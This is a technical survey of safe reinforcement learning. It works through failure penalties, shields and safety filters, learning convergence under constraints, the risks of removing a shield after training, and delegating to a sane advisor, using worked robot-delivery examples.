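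The required penalty depends on the reward as much as on the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the target position, any positive penalty for failure was enough. A reward of 1 for being near that position at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect it while speeding towards failure. A reward that was reduced for high speed and thrust required a penalty of 136.

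### Two formulas for the penalty

Miller and colleagues, whose systems switch between an untrusted controller and a safety controller, derive a penalty from the size of the problem. For an environment with n states and rewards between 0 and r_max, they replace the reward in every unsafe state with

−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

In a deterministic environment, a policy that fixes one action per state either reaches an unsafe state in fewer than n steps or never does. If it reaches one, the penalty exceeds everything the policy could earn, so the policy's total value is negative. Safe policies never have a negative value. The designer can therefore also use the sign of the new optimal value to determine whether a safe policy exists.

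This penalty can be far larger than necessary. With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and 1,000 states, it has 47 digits, while the formula in *Safe Value Functions* gives a penalty of about 23 if failure follows within ten steps. Massiani and colleagues make their comparison when the agent leaves the safe region, so only the time from then until failure matters. Miller and colleagues make theirs from the start of the run, so they have to allow for the longest possible delay before failure. For random transitions, they also divide by the smallest probability of any path of length n, which makes the penalty even larger.

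The experiments used the maximum episode length in place of n, which was 150 steps for cruise control and 400 for the other scenarios. With γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step for using the untrusted controller, the formula gives penalties of about 420 and 1,500. Training of the neural networks ran for 20 rounds of 200,000 steps each, and the best of the safe networks was kept. The comparison method computes which states the untrusted controller could reach and switches if any of them lies outside a permitted set.

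| Scenario | Use of the untrusted controller, learned switching | Use of the untrusted controller, reachability method |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method violated safety in 100 trials with random parameters. In two scenarios, however, the reachability method used the untrusted controller more, so training had found a safe policy but not the best one. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and a penalty can't guarantee that training will find one.

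Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, which need not be zero. With rewards between R_min and R_max, their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for an unsafe ending just below

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/C }.

D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. C is the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, where the difference for a pair is the largest gap, over all states, in their probabilities of ending safely. The idea is that a policy riskier than necessary raises the probability of the penalty by at least C from some state, and can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in other rewards to make up for it. Read literally, the definition makes C zero whenever two policies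 are equally safe, such as when they take different safe routes to the same goal, so it has to exclude such pairs.

The paper also claims that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task. The route example is a counterexample. Without discounting, D is 2 and C is 0.1, so the formula gives a penalty of −10 × 2/0.1 = −200. But even with no penalty for falling, the long route is worth 10 and the ledge 9, so the robot takes the long route. The formula's penalty is larger than many tasks need because it has to be enough for every reward in the given range.

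D and C are hard to measure, so the learning algorithm leaves C out and sets the penalty to the lowest state value it has estimated so far minus the highest, or to the lowest reward seen if that is lower. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues keep this rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026) and note that it adds no settings to tune. In the 2023 experiments, an agent crossed a small grid with lava while a quarter of its actions were replaced by random ones. Over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, large fixed penalties slowed learning and small ones left unsafe policies, while the learned penalty balanced speed and safety well.

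In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and each collision ended the episode. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often than with three standard algorithms, two of them designed for constraints, but it also earned lower returns. When collisions no longer ended the episode, which breaks an assumption of the theorem, the robot struggled to collect rewards while avoiding the hazards.

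One option is to end the run at the first violation instead of choosing a penalty. *MOPA*, a method for learning safely from stored experience, defines an "early terminated" problem that it describes as having the same optimal value function as the constrained one. But termination without an added penalty isn't always enough, because the agent loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards. In the route example, a fall already ends the run, and with γ = 0.8 and c = 0 the ledge is still the better route.

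### When a huge penalty stops the work

If larger penalties never do harm, the obvious advice is to choose an enormous one. A small change to the route example shows what can go wrong. Let γ = 0.9, let the long route carry a 1 per cent chance of a fall, and let the robot also have the option of staying home, which is worth 0. A fall on the long route happens at the second step, so the values are

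ledge: 9 − 0.1c

long route: 0.9 × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01c) = 8.91 − 0.009c

home: 0

The long route beats the ledge if c is above about 0.99, and beats staying home if c is below 990. A designer who sets c to 10,000 to be on the safe side gets a robot that never delivers anything. The window narrows as the long route becomes more dangerous:

| Chance of a fall on the long route | Values of c for which the long route is best |
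|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 to 990 |
| 5% | 8.2 to 190 |
| 9% | 43 to 101 |
| 10% | None |

The example breaks Massiani and colleagues' assumption that the environment is deterministic. In their setting, the best safe policy never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty can't lower that policy's return. In the example, the policy the designer wants incurs it in one run out of a hundred. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random environments where some policy avoids failure with certainty, and penalties to harm performance where no policy does.

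Staying home carries no risk, so a huge penalty selects it, as guaranteed, even though the best policy with no risk is worthless here. The formula from *ROSARL* has the same result. Without discounting, the robot prefers to stay home for any c above 990, and the formula gives a penalty of 2,000 because D is 2 and C is 0.01.

Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can also lead to poor exploration and badly conditioned calculations during training, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Their proof also requires exact values. A neural network that lowers its estimate for states beyond the edge may lower it for safe states nearby as well, and they leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

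A ban on the ledge has no such upper limit. With c = 0 and the ledge closed, the long route is worth 8.91 and home is worth 0, so the robot delivers the parcel. The designer has to know which action to forbid but doesn't have to find a value of c within a particular range.

### Loosening the shield or the rule

The shield may be causing the conflict, which is worth checking before loosening a rule. With γ = 0.9, c = 10 and the original risk-free long route, the ban on the ledge is strongly compatible. But suppose the shield also keeps the robot a metre away from the edge, and part of the long route lies within that metre. The robot then has to go through the storeroom, which is worth 8.1 instead of 9, so the shield causes a loss of 0.9 that the rule alone would not.

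Penalizing the robot for entering the margin is the wrong fix here, because the parcel would still take the storeroom route even though the shield would be formally compatible with the reward. Shrinking the margin recovers the 0.9 if the extra metre isn't needed. A margin that allows for wind or sensor error is part of what safety requires, so the designer needs evidence before removing it.

In the cruise-control experiment, Miller and colleagues gave the reachability method the set of states from which the safety controller can always recover. The method let the untrusted controller drive 19.5 per cent of the time. Learned switching raised this to 65.3 per cent with no violations in 100 trials. Much of the restriction therefore seems to have come from the switching method, though 100 trials can't prove that a policy is safe.

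One can find out how much a shield blocks unnecessarily by comparing the region it allows with the largest region in which the agent can stay safe. In a finite deterministic environment, the method of Massiani and colleagues finds this largest region if one sets the task reward to zero and penalizes failure by any positive amount. The agent can avoid failure from every state with value zero, and all other states have a negative value. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues warn that confining an agent to a smaller region can hurt performance, and show that a filter that blocks only what safety requires causes no loss of performance beyond what the safety requirement itself causes.

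If the rule is the obstacle, loosening it gives up some safety, but this can be reasonable when no useful policy can provide the certainty the rule requires. In the example with the risky long route, where γ = 0.9 and c = 10, that route is worth 8.82. A rule that the robot must never risk a fall forces it to stay home, for a loss of 8.82. A cap of 1 per cent on the probability of a fall is strongly compatible, because the long route is the only optimal policy and meets the cap exactly. Halving the cap to 0.5 per cent would keep the robot at home half the time, for a loss of 4.41.

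Risk budgets permit rare catastrophic failures in individual runs, which is why Oh and colleagues object to them in general. That is a good reason to keep a strict ban when a policy can satisfy it and still do the job, as in the original route example. If no policy can do both, the designer must either tolerate some risk or give up the task.

### Accepting the loss when the reward is wrong

The loss of a constraint is measured with the reward as written. If that reward is wrong, the loss can be wrong too, even in its sign. Suppose γ = 0.8 and c = 0, but each fall really does harm worth h, perhaps to people under the ledge. The ban appears to cost 1. In fact it changes the value of a delivery by

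0.1h − 1,

which is a gain if h is above 10. For h = 30, the apparent loss of 1 is a real gain of 2.

The designer could instead include h in the reward as a penalty, but this requires a value for h, and too high a value can make the robot go home once the long route carries some risk. The designer can justify the ban knowing only that h is more than 10. People can often agree that an injury is worse than a late parcel without agreeing on how much worse.

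In the satellite example, the conflict arose because the reward counted position and ignored speed. The task was to come to rest at the target, and a reward for exactly that never favoured failure, because the satellite could reach the target from every state where it could still avoid failing. Under the position-only reward, a safety rule would reduce the measured return by stopping the satellite from collecting reward on its way to a crash, but earning reward that way was never the goal. Massiani and colleagues observe that penalties become critical precisely when a stand-in reward is poorly specified.

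Accepting the loss leaves a reward that still favours the ledge. If someone switches off the shield, a robot that follows this reward will cross, and it will fall in one run out of ten. Miller and colleagues count this dependence against shielding, since the shield has to stay in place for as long as the system runs. The loss may also be real. If the parcel contains urgent medicine and a fall would only dent a cheap robot, γ = 0.8 and a small c may describe the situation correctly, and then the ban is the part to change.

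A designer who is sure that the harm from a fall exceeds 10, but not by how much, can combine a moderate penalty with the ban. With γ = 0.8 and a 1 per cent risk on the long route, a penalty of 20 is well within the range, about 12 to 990, that makes the long route optimal even if the shield fails. The ban still holds if training leaves the robot with a poor estimate of the two routes' values.

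## Learning with the constraint in force

Penalties, looser rules and accepted losses affect which policy is best, but they don't determine whether an agent finds that policy by trial and error. Because a shield prevents some of those trials, a learning agent can miss a compliant optimal policy, and it can learn a policy that is safe only while the shield is on.

### What the agent has to try

Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

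Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In a finite MDP with discounted rewards, the estimates converge to Q∗ if the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Chen calls this second requirement persistent exploration.

A ban violates it immediately. If a preemptive shield takes the ledge off the robot's list, the estimate for the ledge keeps its initial value forever. Whether this matters depends on how the program uses the estimate. In the route example with γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the ban is strongly compatible. If the robot starts at a depot, it can walk to the point where the two routes begin, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, or hand the parcel to a courier for an immediate reward of 8.5. The courier is the better choice.

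Now suppose the programmer sets all initial estimates to 12 to encourage exploration, and the program takes the maximum over all actions, including forbidden ones. The estimate for the ledge stays at 12, so walking seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. However much it trains, the robot keeps walking and earns 8.1 by the long route, which is 0.4 less than the best it could earn with or without the ban.

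The remedy is to take the maximum over permitted actions only. The agent's estimates then converge to the values of the shielded problem, provided it explores every permitted action in every state it can still reach. If the shield is weakly compatible with the reward, the shielded problem's value at the start is V∗.

### When learning converges under a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues prove convergence by treating the environment and the shield as one larger MDP. Each of its states combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield's memory. Since the result is an ordinary MDP, any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on it too. The argument places two requirements on the design:

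- The agent must be able to observe the shield's memory as well as the environment.
- A shield that substitutes actions must do so according to fixed probabilities. These may depend on the state, the shield's memory and the agent's proposal, but they can't change during training.

The agent needs to see the shield's memory because some rules, such as the water tank's wear rule, depend on the past. An agent that observes only the water level and the valve can't tell whether the valve has been closed long enough to open again, so the same choice has different effects in situations that look identical to the agent. The Markov assumption then fails for what the agent observes, and the convergence proofs no longer apply. A ban on certain states usually needs no memory, and in that case the agent can learn from the environment's state alone.

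The probabilities must be fixed for a similar reason. If a technician changes the substitute for the ledge from "take the long route" to "wait" halfway through training, the value of proposing the ledge changes, and the agent's earlier experience becomes misleading.

When both requirements hold, the agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, so further training can't recover a loss that the shield causes.

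Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to learn about an action that it proposed but a shield replaced. The agent can credit the proposed action with the reward that the substitute earned. It then has no reason to stop proposing forbidden actions, because each one works as well as its substitute. Alternatively, the agent can record a punishment for the proposed action.

Punishing an agent for proposing forbidden actions doesn't guarantee that it stops proposing them. Suppose every step normally gives a reward of −1, but the agent records a punishment of −0.5 instead when it proposes a forbidden action. The proposal leads to the same next state as choosing the substitute directly, so its higher recorded reward makes it look better.

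The choice affected what agents learned in the experiments. On a 15-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting the walls or an opponent that circled the centre. The robot submitted either one proposed action or a ranking of up to three, and the shield carried out the first safe action on the list. All the robots faced the same rule, but only the one that submitted rankings of three and received no punishments found the optimal path. The others settled on worse paths.

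Shields also sped up learning in several experiments. In the water tank, Q-learning and a related algorithm, SARSA, reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much faster with one. Learning was faster on the grids partly because an agent that ranks its proposed actions can update its estimates for several rejected ones in one step. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the rules specified when a submarine had to surface and when it was not allowed to, shielding did not change the agent's performance.

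### Rules that depend on how the agent arrived

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the agent learns the best policy under the rule. But Chen wants the agent to obey a rule throughout training and still learn the Q∗ of the problem without the rule. This is possible only if the rule never permanently removes an action from a state. Chen's supervisor, a kind of shield, therefore decides based on the sequence of actions the agent has taken since the start of the episode, so it may forbid an action on one visit to a state and permit it on another.

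One of Chen's motivating cases is a wheeled robot whose faulty motor drive is more likely to break down after two right turns in a row. The robot may turn right anywhere, but not twice in succession.

The theorem applies to finite, deterministic environments that the designer knows, and to agents that give every permitted action a positive probability. A supervisor that permits exactly the sequences allowed by the rule preserves optimality, in Chen's sense, if and only if the following condition holds:

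For every non-goal state s and every action a, some permitted sequence leads from the start to s and can then continue with a.

Chen describes such a rule as covering the environment. The condition is sufficient because the agent has a positive probability of choosing each action in the permitted sequence that ends with a in s, and in a deterministic environment these actions always lead to s. The agent therefore has a positive chance of trying a in s in every episode, and over infinitely many episodes it does so infinitely often. The condition is also necessary, because without such a sequence the agent never tries a in s.

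Two rules on Chen's 4-by-4 grid show the difference. As before, the agent crosses from the top left corner to the bottom right with the same penalty for every step, so without any rule an optimal path takes six steps. The agent can also move up and left.

| Rule | What the supervisor remembers | Cells where the agent can never try "right" | Shortest permitted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two right moves in a row | Whether the last move was to the right | None | 6 steps |
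| Right only immediately after two moves up | How many of the latest moves were up, counting to two | All seven non-goal cells in the lower two rows | 12 steps |

The rule against two right moves in a row means that if the agent enters the cell to the right of the start by moving right, the supervisor blocks another right move. But the agent can also reach that cell by going down, right and up, and the supervisor then lets it move right. Every cell has a neighbour above or below it, so the agent can always arrive vertically and then try moving right.

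Under the other rule, the agent may move right only if it has just moved up twice. Even from the bottom row, two moves up take the agent to the second row from the top, so it can never move right in the lower two rows, and its estimates for doing so keep their initial values. This rule also lengthens the best path. The quickest permitted way to the goal is to bump into the top edge twice before each of the three moves to the right, and then go down three times.

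A program can check the condition by listing every combination of cell and supervisor memory that the agent can reach. For each cell, it collects the actions permitted in at least one of that cell's combinations. The rule covers the grid if this yields all four actions for every non-goal cell. The rule against two right moves has at most 16 × 2 = 32 combinations.

However, knowing Q∗ isn't enough for the agent to behave optimally while the rule is in force. In the two-row version of the grid, the agent can try everything under the rule against two right moves in a row, but the best permitted path has five steps instead of four: right, down, right, into the edge, right. At the start, Q∗ gives moving right and moving down the same value, since both lie on four-step paths when there is no rule. If the agent breaks the tie by moving down and then always takes the permitted action with the highest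 Q∗, it has to bump into the edge twice and needs six steps.

An agent learns to start by moving right if it keeps separate estimates depending on whether its last move was to the right. That information is the shield's memory, which Alshiekh and colleagues require the agent to observe. Their approach suits a rule that stays in force after training, while Chen's suits a rule that applies only during training.

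Chen's condition also can't hold for an unconditional ban, such as the one on the ledge, because the agent never tries the banned action. The agent therefore can't learn the ledge's value, but the ban may still be compatible with the reward, and the agent may still find an optimal policy.

The supervisor can enforce the rule without a model of the environment, but checking the condition requires one. Without a model, the supervisor can't look ahead, so it may leave the agent with no permitted action, which ends the episode early.

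### A safety filter as part of the environment

The theorem by Oh and colleagues applies even if the agent has no information that a safety filter exists. The constraint is that the agent must never enter a failure state. Let Ω be the largest set of states within which the agent can avoid failure with certainty, and call an action safe if it can't lead out of Ω. A perfect safety filter replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. The agent then learns in a "filtered" MDP, where proposing an unsafe action has the reward and consequences of its substitute.

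Apart from technical conditions for infinite state spaces, the assumptions are these:

- Rewards are bounded and discounted, and neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change over time.
- Every training episode starts in Ω.
- A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time.

Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves Ω during training, whichever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered MDP, though the proof assumes that the algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there too. If a policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered MDP and the agent runs it through the same filter after training, the resulting behaviour is safe and within ε of the best safe policy.

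The proof of this last part compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP, the maximum is taken over all proposals after the filter corrects them, while in the original MDP with the rule imposed, it is taken over the safe actions. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so the two maxima are always equal. Because each equation has only one solution, the optimal values are also equal.

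The theorem thus guarantees the value of the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't degrade long-run performance, but this holds only relative to other safe policies. In the route example with γ = 0.8 and c = 5, an agent behind a perfect filter correctly learns that it can earn 8, although V∗ is 8.5. The two values are equal only if the rule's loss is zero.

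The theorem also assumes that the filter is on during training. Earlier studies that Oh and colleagues cite found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and oscillate as the filter overrides them. In the five-state delivery problem, a robot trained without a filter may learn to cross the yard and jump from the ledge, which is as good as taking the corridor. Adding the filter afterwards makes the robot climb down in half of all runs, for a loss of 0.405. If it had trained with the filter on, it would have learned to take the corridor and lost nothing. When the filter is strongly compatible with the reward, an exactly optimal policy never triggers it, so it doesn't matter whether the filter is added before or after training.

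Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small car that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or leaving a square area. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving faster and staying closer to a circle, and it had to avoid crossing the surrounding walls.

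The experiments used two neural-network filters. The value-based filter directly estimates whether a state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the next 100 steps under a fallback policy and allows a proposed action only if the car can reach a known safe condition, such as standing still. The filtered agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm that adds a reward for randomness. One comparison agent used SAC without a filter, and each of its episodes ended at the first violation. Another used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which keeps the expected cost of violations below a set limit. Each method ran with five different random seeds.

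With the rollout-based filter, the car never violated the constraint during training in either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison agent committed. In the Goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as unfiltered SAC within 100,000 steps, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than the others.

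These results show that filtering needn't slow learning, but they are weak evidence about how much a safety rule reduces the best achievable return. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the pillars anyway, as Oh and colleagues note. In the Circle task, the rewarding circle lies inside the walls. The car therefore has little to gain from breaking the rule in either task. The unfiltered SAC agent also lost all future reward when it violated the rule, so its return doesn't estimate the unconstrained optimum. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the filters in the experiment, because they are neural networks that only approximate a perfect filter.

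### Learning to spend a risk allowance

If the rule allows some risk, the agent also has to learn where to take it. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent divide its risk allowance among the possible next states, as in the yard example. The designer has to know every transition probability that affects safety, but not the rewards.

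If the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risk from every state, the best policy it allows is the best safe policy. If it uses only upper bounds on that risk, the value of the best policy it allows approaches the best safe value as the bounds tighten, provided some policy stays strictly below the cap. This condition fails if, for example, the safest available route has a 1 per cent risk of a fall and the cap is also 1 per cent. With an upper bound of 1.1 per cent, the designer can't build a shield, because even the safest policy appears to exceed the cap.

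Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a known model. Their rule is a budget for expected cost, and the agent learns from experience how much cost each action leads to. When the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield blends in the action with the lowest estimated cost. In the route example with a budget of 0.05 falls, a robot that always wants to take the ledge would cause 0.1 falls on average. The shield gives the long route a weight of

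(0.1 − 0.05) / (0.1 − 0) = 0.5,

so the robot crosses half the time. With γ = 0.8 and c = 0, this is the best mixture that the budget allows. The optimality theorem in *PROSH* doesn't cover this case, however, because it applies only to deterministic environments and a fall is a matter of chance.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, uses samples to estimate ranges that contain the true transition probabilities with high confidence. The ranges narrow as data accumulates, so the shield becomes less restrictive.

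| Method | What the designer needs | Safety during training | When it preserves the best safe value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic shielding | Known safety-relevant probabilities | Guaranteed | With exact risk values, or in the limit as the bounds tighten |
| *PROSH* | No model, but accurate cost estimates | Up to an error that depends on the cost estimates | In deterministic environments |
| Robust shielding | Sampled transitions | Guaranteed with high confidence | In the limit of unlimited samples |

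As with the safety filter, the benchmark in all three cases is the best safe policy, not V∗.

Learning can be slow even when the constraint causes only a small loss in reward. In experiments with probabilistic shielding, an agent trained with PPO had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava, where 4 per cent of its moves went in a random direction and the probability of falling into the lava was capped at 1 per cent. Without a shield, the agent almost immediately found the direct path, which was too risky. With a shield, it had to discover the way over a bridge or around the lava and took significantly longer, but it still ended with a total reward of 1 or nearly 1, where 1 was the maximum. The shield also enlarges the problem, because the agent has to learn how to divide its allowed risk as well as where to go.

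### Taking the shield away

A designer may want to remove the shield after training, perhaps because it needs sensors or computing power that the finished robot won't have. Weak compatibility does not make removal safe, because some optimal policies may break the rule. If the two routes tie, later training or a change in how the program breaks ties could send the robot across the ledge.

Strong compatibility protects a policy that is optimal in the problem without the shield. But an agent trained behind a shield learns a policy that is optimal in the shielded problem, which may not be optimal without the shield. For example, the ban is strongly compatible when γ = 0.9 and c = 10. If a filter replaces the ledge with the long route, both proposals earn 9, so the trained robot may propose the ledge every time. If it does, it will cross the ledge on every delivery once the designer removes the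 filter. It then falls in one run out of ten, and its expected return drops from 9 to 8.

If a preemptive shield kept the ledge off the list of available actions during training, the robot's estimate for the ledge still has its initial value. Once the shield is removed, a robot whose estimates all started at 0 will go round, while one whose estimates started at 12 will cross. With a neural network, the initial value doesn't reliably predict the robot's choice, because training on permitted actions also changes the estimates for forbidden ones. A forbidden action may also take the robot into states that the shield always kept it out of, where it has never practised.

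Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on, whether the agent receives a penalty for a rejected action or the reward of the action that replaces it. Oh and colleagues likewise recommend using the same filter in training and deployment.

Further training without the shield can correct the estimates if the ban is strongly compatible, but the robot has to fall to learn. Early experience may even mislead it, because there is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance that ten crossings in a row all succeed, and each success earns 10, more than the 9 it gets by going round.

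SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prepares the agent for the constraint's removal. During training, a backup policy takes over if the agent proposes an action that is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a set threshold. The learning algorithm treats this intervention as the end of the episode and adds a penalty. The agent gets no reward for what the backup does next, so it learns to avoid proposing actions that trigger an intervention.

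In the route example with γ = 0.9 and c = 10, suppose an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. Proposing the ledge is then worth −1 and taking the long route is worth 9, so the gap is 10 instead of 1. A policy within 0.05 of the optimum can propose the ledge at most 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent under the original reward. However, if the intervention rule is too strict, the agent also learns to avoid harmless actions.

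SAILR has safety guarantees both during training and after the intervention mechanism is removed. In experiments, it violated constraints far less during training than standard methods for safe and constrained learning, and it learned policies that performed well and could run safely without intervention.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) studied agents that can't observe the full state of their environment and rarely receive a reward. A well-integrated shield kept these agents safe and could improve their speed of learning and final performance. The agents also remained safe when the researchers switched the shield off after an initial period of training, so a designer could drop a shield that is too conservative. These results come from experiments on particular tasks and algorithms, so they don't contradict the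 warning by Alshiekh and colleagues, which concerns what a designer can guarantee.

Before removing a shield that substitutes actions, a designer can count the runs in which it intervenes. Until the first intervention, a run with the shield is identical to a run without it, so the share of runs with an intervention estimates the probability that the agent would take a forbidden action during a run without the shield. After about 3,000 runs with no intervention, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that this probability is below one in a thousand, as long as the policy and the operating conditions stay the same. A preemptive shield offers the agent only allowed actions, so there are no interventions to count, and the designer has to record what the agent would choose from the full list of actions.

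## Compatibility when the environment is unknown

Safety filters and most risk-limiting shields rely on a designer who knows in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent that doesn't know this can't learn it by trying everything if some mistakes are permanent. Any guarantee for such an agent requires an assumption about where it can find actions that are both safe and rewarding. One possible source is a person the agent can ask for help.

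### Regret and traps

The regret of a learning agent is the value it loses compared with the best policy for its environment:

regret = V∗(s₀) − V^π(s₀).

Here π is everything the agent does, including its mistakes while learning. If the agent obeys a constraint throughout, and K is the highest value that compliant policies can reach, the regret splits into two parts:

regret = (V∗ − K) + (K − V^π).

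The first bracket is the loss from the constraint. The second is the value the agent loses because it doesn't know the best compliant policy from the start. With rewards between 0 and 1, total value can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so learning theorists want regret to become a negligible share of that maximum as γ approaches 1.

Traps can make it impossible to guarantee near-optimal reward in an unknown environment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that earns 1 on every step as long as it takes action a, but earns 0 forever after if it ever takes action b. In a second possible environment, the two actions are swapped. Let p be the probability that a learner's first action is a. The first action is ruinous with probability 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, so the learner's expected regrets in the two environments add up to at least 1/(1 − γ)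 if the ruinous step itself earns nothing. In at least one environment, it therefore loses an average of at least 5 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, and at least 50 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. Choosing the first action by a coin toss and then repeating whatever worked loses exactly half on average in both environments, which is the best worst-case result any method can achieve.

A ban on the ruinous action would be strongly compatible with the reward in each environment. But the agent can't obey this ban without knowing which action it covers, and unlike the agent in the "look" example, it has no harmless way to find out.

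Most theoretical work avoids the problem through its assumptions. Some of it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way of doing this, which is to judge the agent only on the states it reaches. An agent that has entered a trap then counts as successful, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in these settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

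### The merely sane advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or hand the current step to an advisor, who picks from the same set of actions. The agent observes the advisor's choice and the result. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* compares this to a person and a program that take turns pressing the keys of one keyboard. A person and a robot cooking together wouldn't fit this setup, because a human arm and a robot arm have different actions available.

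Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run average reward still within reach.
- There is a Blackwell-optimal action that the advisor takes with probability above ε.

The phrase "merely sane" comes from Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). An earlier setting, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required the advisor to favour the optimal action over all others. Regret in that setting grew with the 2/3 power of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ). With a merely sane advisor, it grew with the 3/4 power, although the agent also observes its own rewards.

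Suppose the robot from the route example makes one delivery after another, and a fall permanently destroys it. The long route earns 10 every two steps, an average of 5 per step. A single crossing of the ledge lowers the expected long-run average to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a sane advisor never crosses. The advisor may wait, since waiting wastes only a step.

| Advisor's habit | Avoids ruin | Might take the best action | What an agent that copies the advisor's range of actions can do |
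|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 19 times out of 20, otherwise goes round | Yes | Yes | Go round every time |
| Always waits | Yes | No | Wait forever and earn nothing |
| Chooses at random between all three | No | Yes | Anything, including crossing the ledge |

Only the advisor in the first row is sane. This advisor earns very little, but an agent that discovers which of the advisor's actions is best can earn the full 5 per step.

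The advisor's habits work like a shield that permits an action in a state only if the advisor might take it there. Because the advisor might take a Blackwell-optimal action in every state, this shield is weakly compatible with the reward from every state, for all γ close enough to 1. Because the advisor avoids ruinous actions, the shield also keeps the agent from giving up long-run reward it could have kept. The shield need not be strongly compatible, because there may be other optimal actions that the advisor never takes.

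Sanity concerns only long-run reward, not safety more broadly. The machine that can dump its waste in a river loses at most two steps of reward each time it dumps, so a sane advisor may dump. If the designer wants to prevent dumping, the advisor must also follow a rule against it.

The 2017 version also covers "corrupt" states, in which the advice and the reward signal are unreliable. The advisor must never move from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and each uncorrupted state must have a very nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. This is another compatibility assumption, since it requires that banning corrupt states lower the optimal value only by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

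### How the agent decides when to delegate

The agent doesn't know the advisor's habits in advance. Kosoy gives it a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies both how the environment responds to actions and how often the advisor takes each action in each state, and the advisor is ε-sane under all of them. The agent knows the reward function. It then proceeds as follows:

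1. Give all hypotheses equal probability.
2. Every T steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. Adopt a policy that is Blackwell optimal under it and uses only actions that the advisor would take with probability above ε.
3. Before each action, check the remaining hypotheses. If there is one under which the advisor would never take this action in this state, delegate.
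4. Update the probabilities after each step, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the T steps it takes any action that passes the check, or delegates if none does.

In the example with actions a and b, one delegation is enough. A sane advisor takes a in the first environment and b in the second, so the agent can tell from the advisor's choice which environment it is in before taking any risk.

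According to a correction from Kosoy in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the agent can take an action if it is fairly confident that the advisor could take it in the current state. The text earlier describes the agent as restricted to actions it has seen the advisor take. Under the corrected rule, the agent can act in a state where it has never watched the advisor, and the regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

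The threshold η prevents endless delegation. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to ask for help on every step. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below η, at the risk of discarding the true one. The probability that this ever happens is at most η(N − 1).

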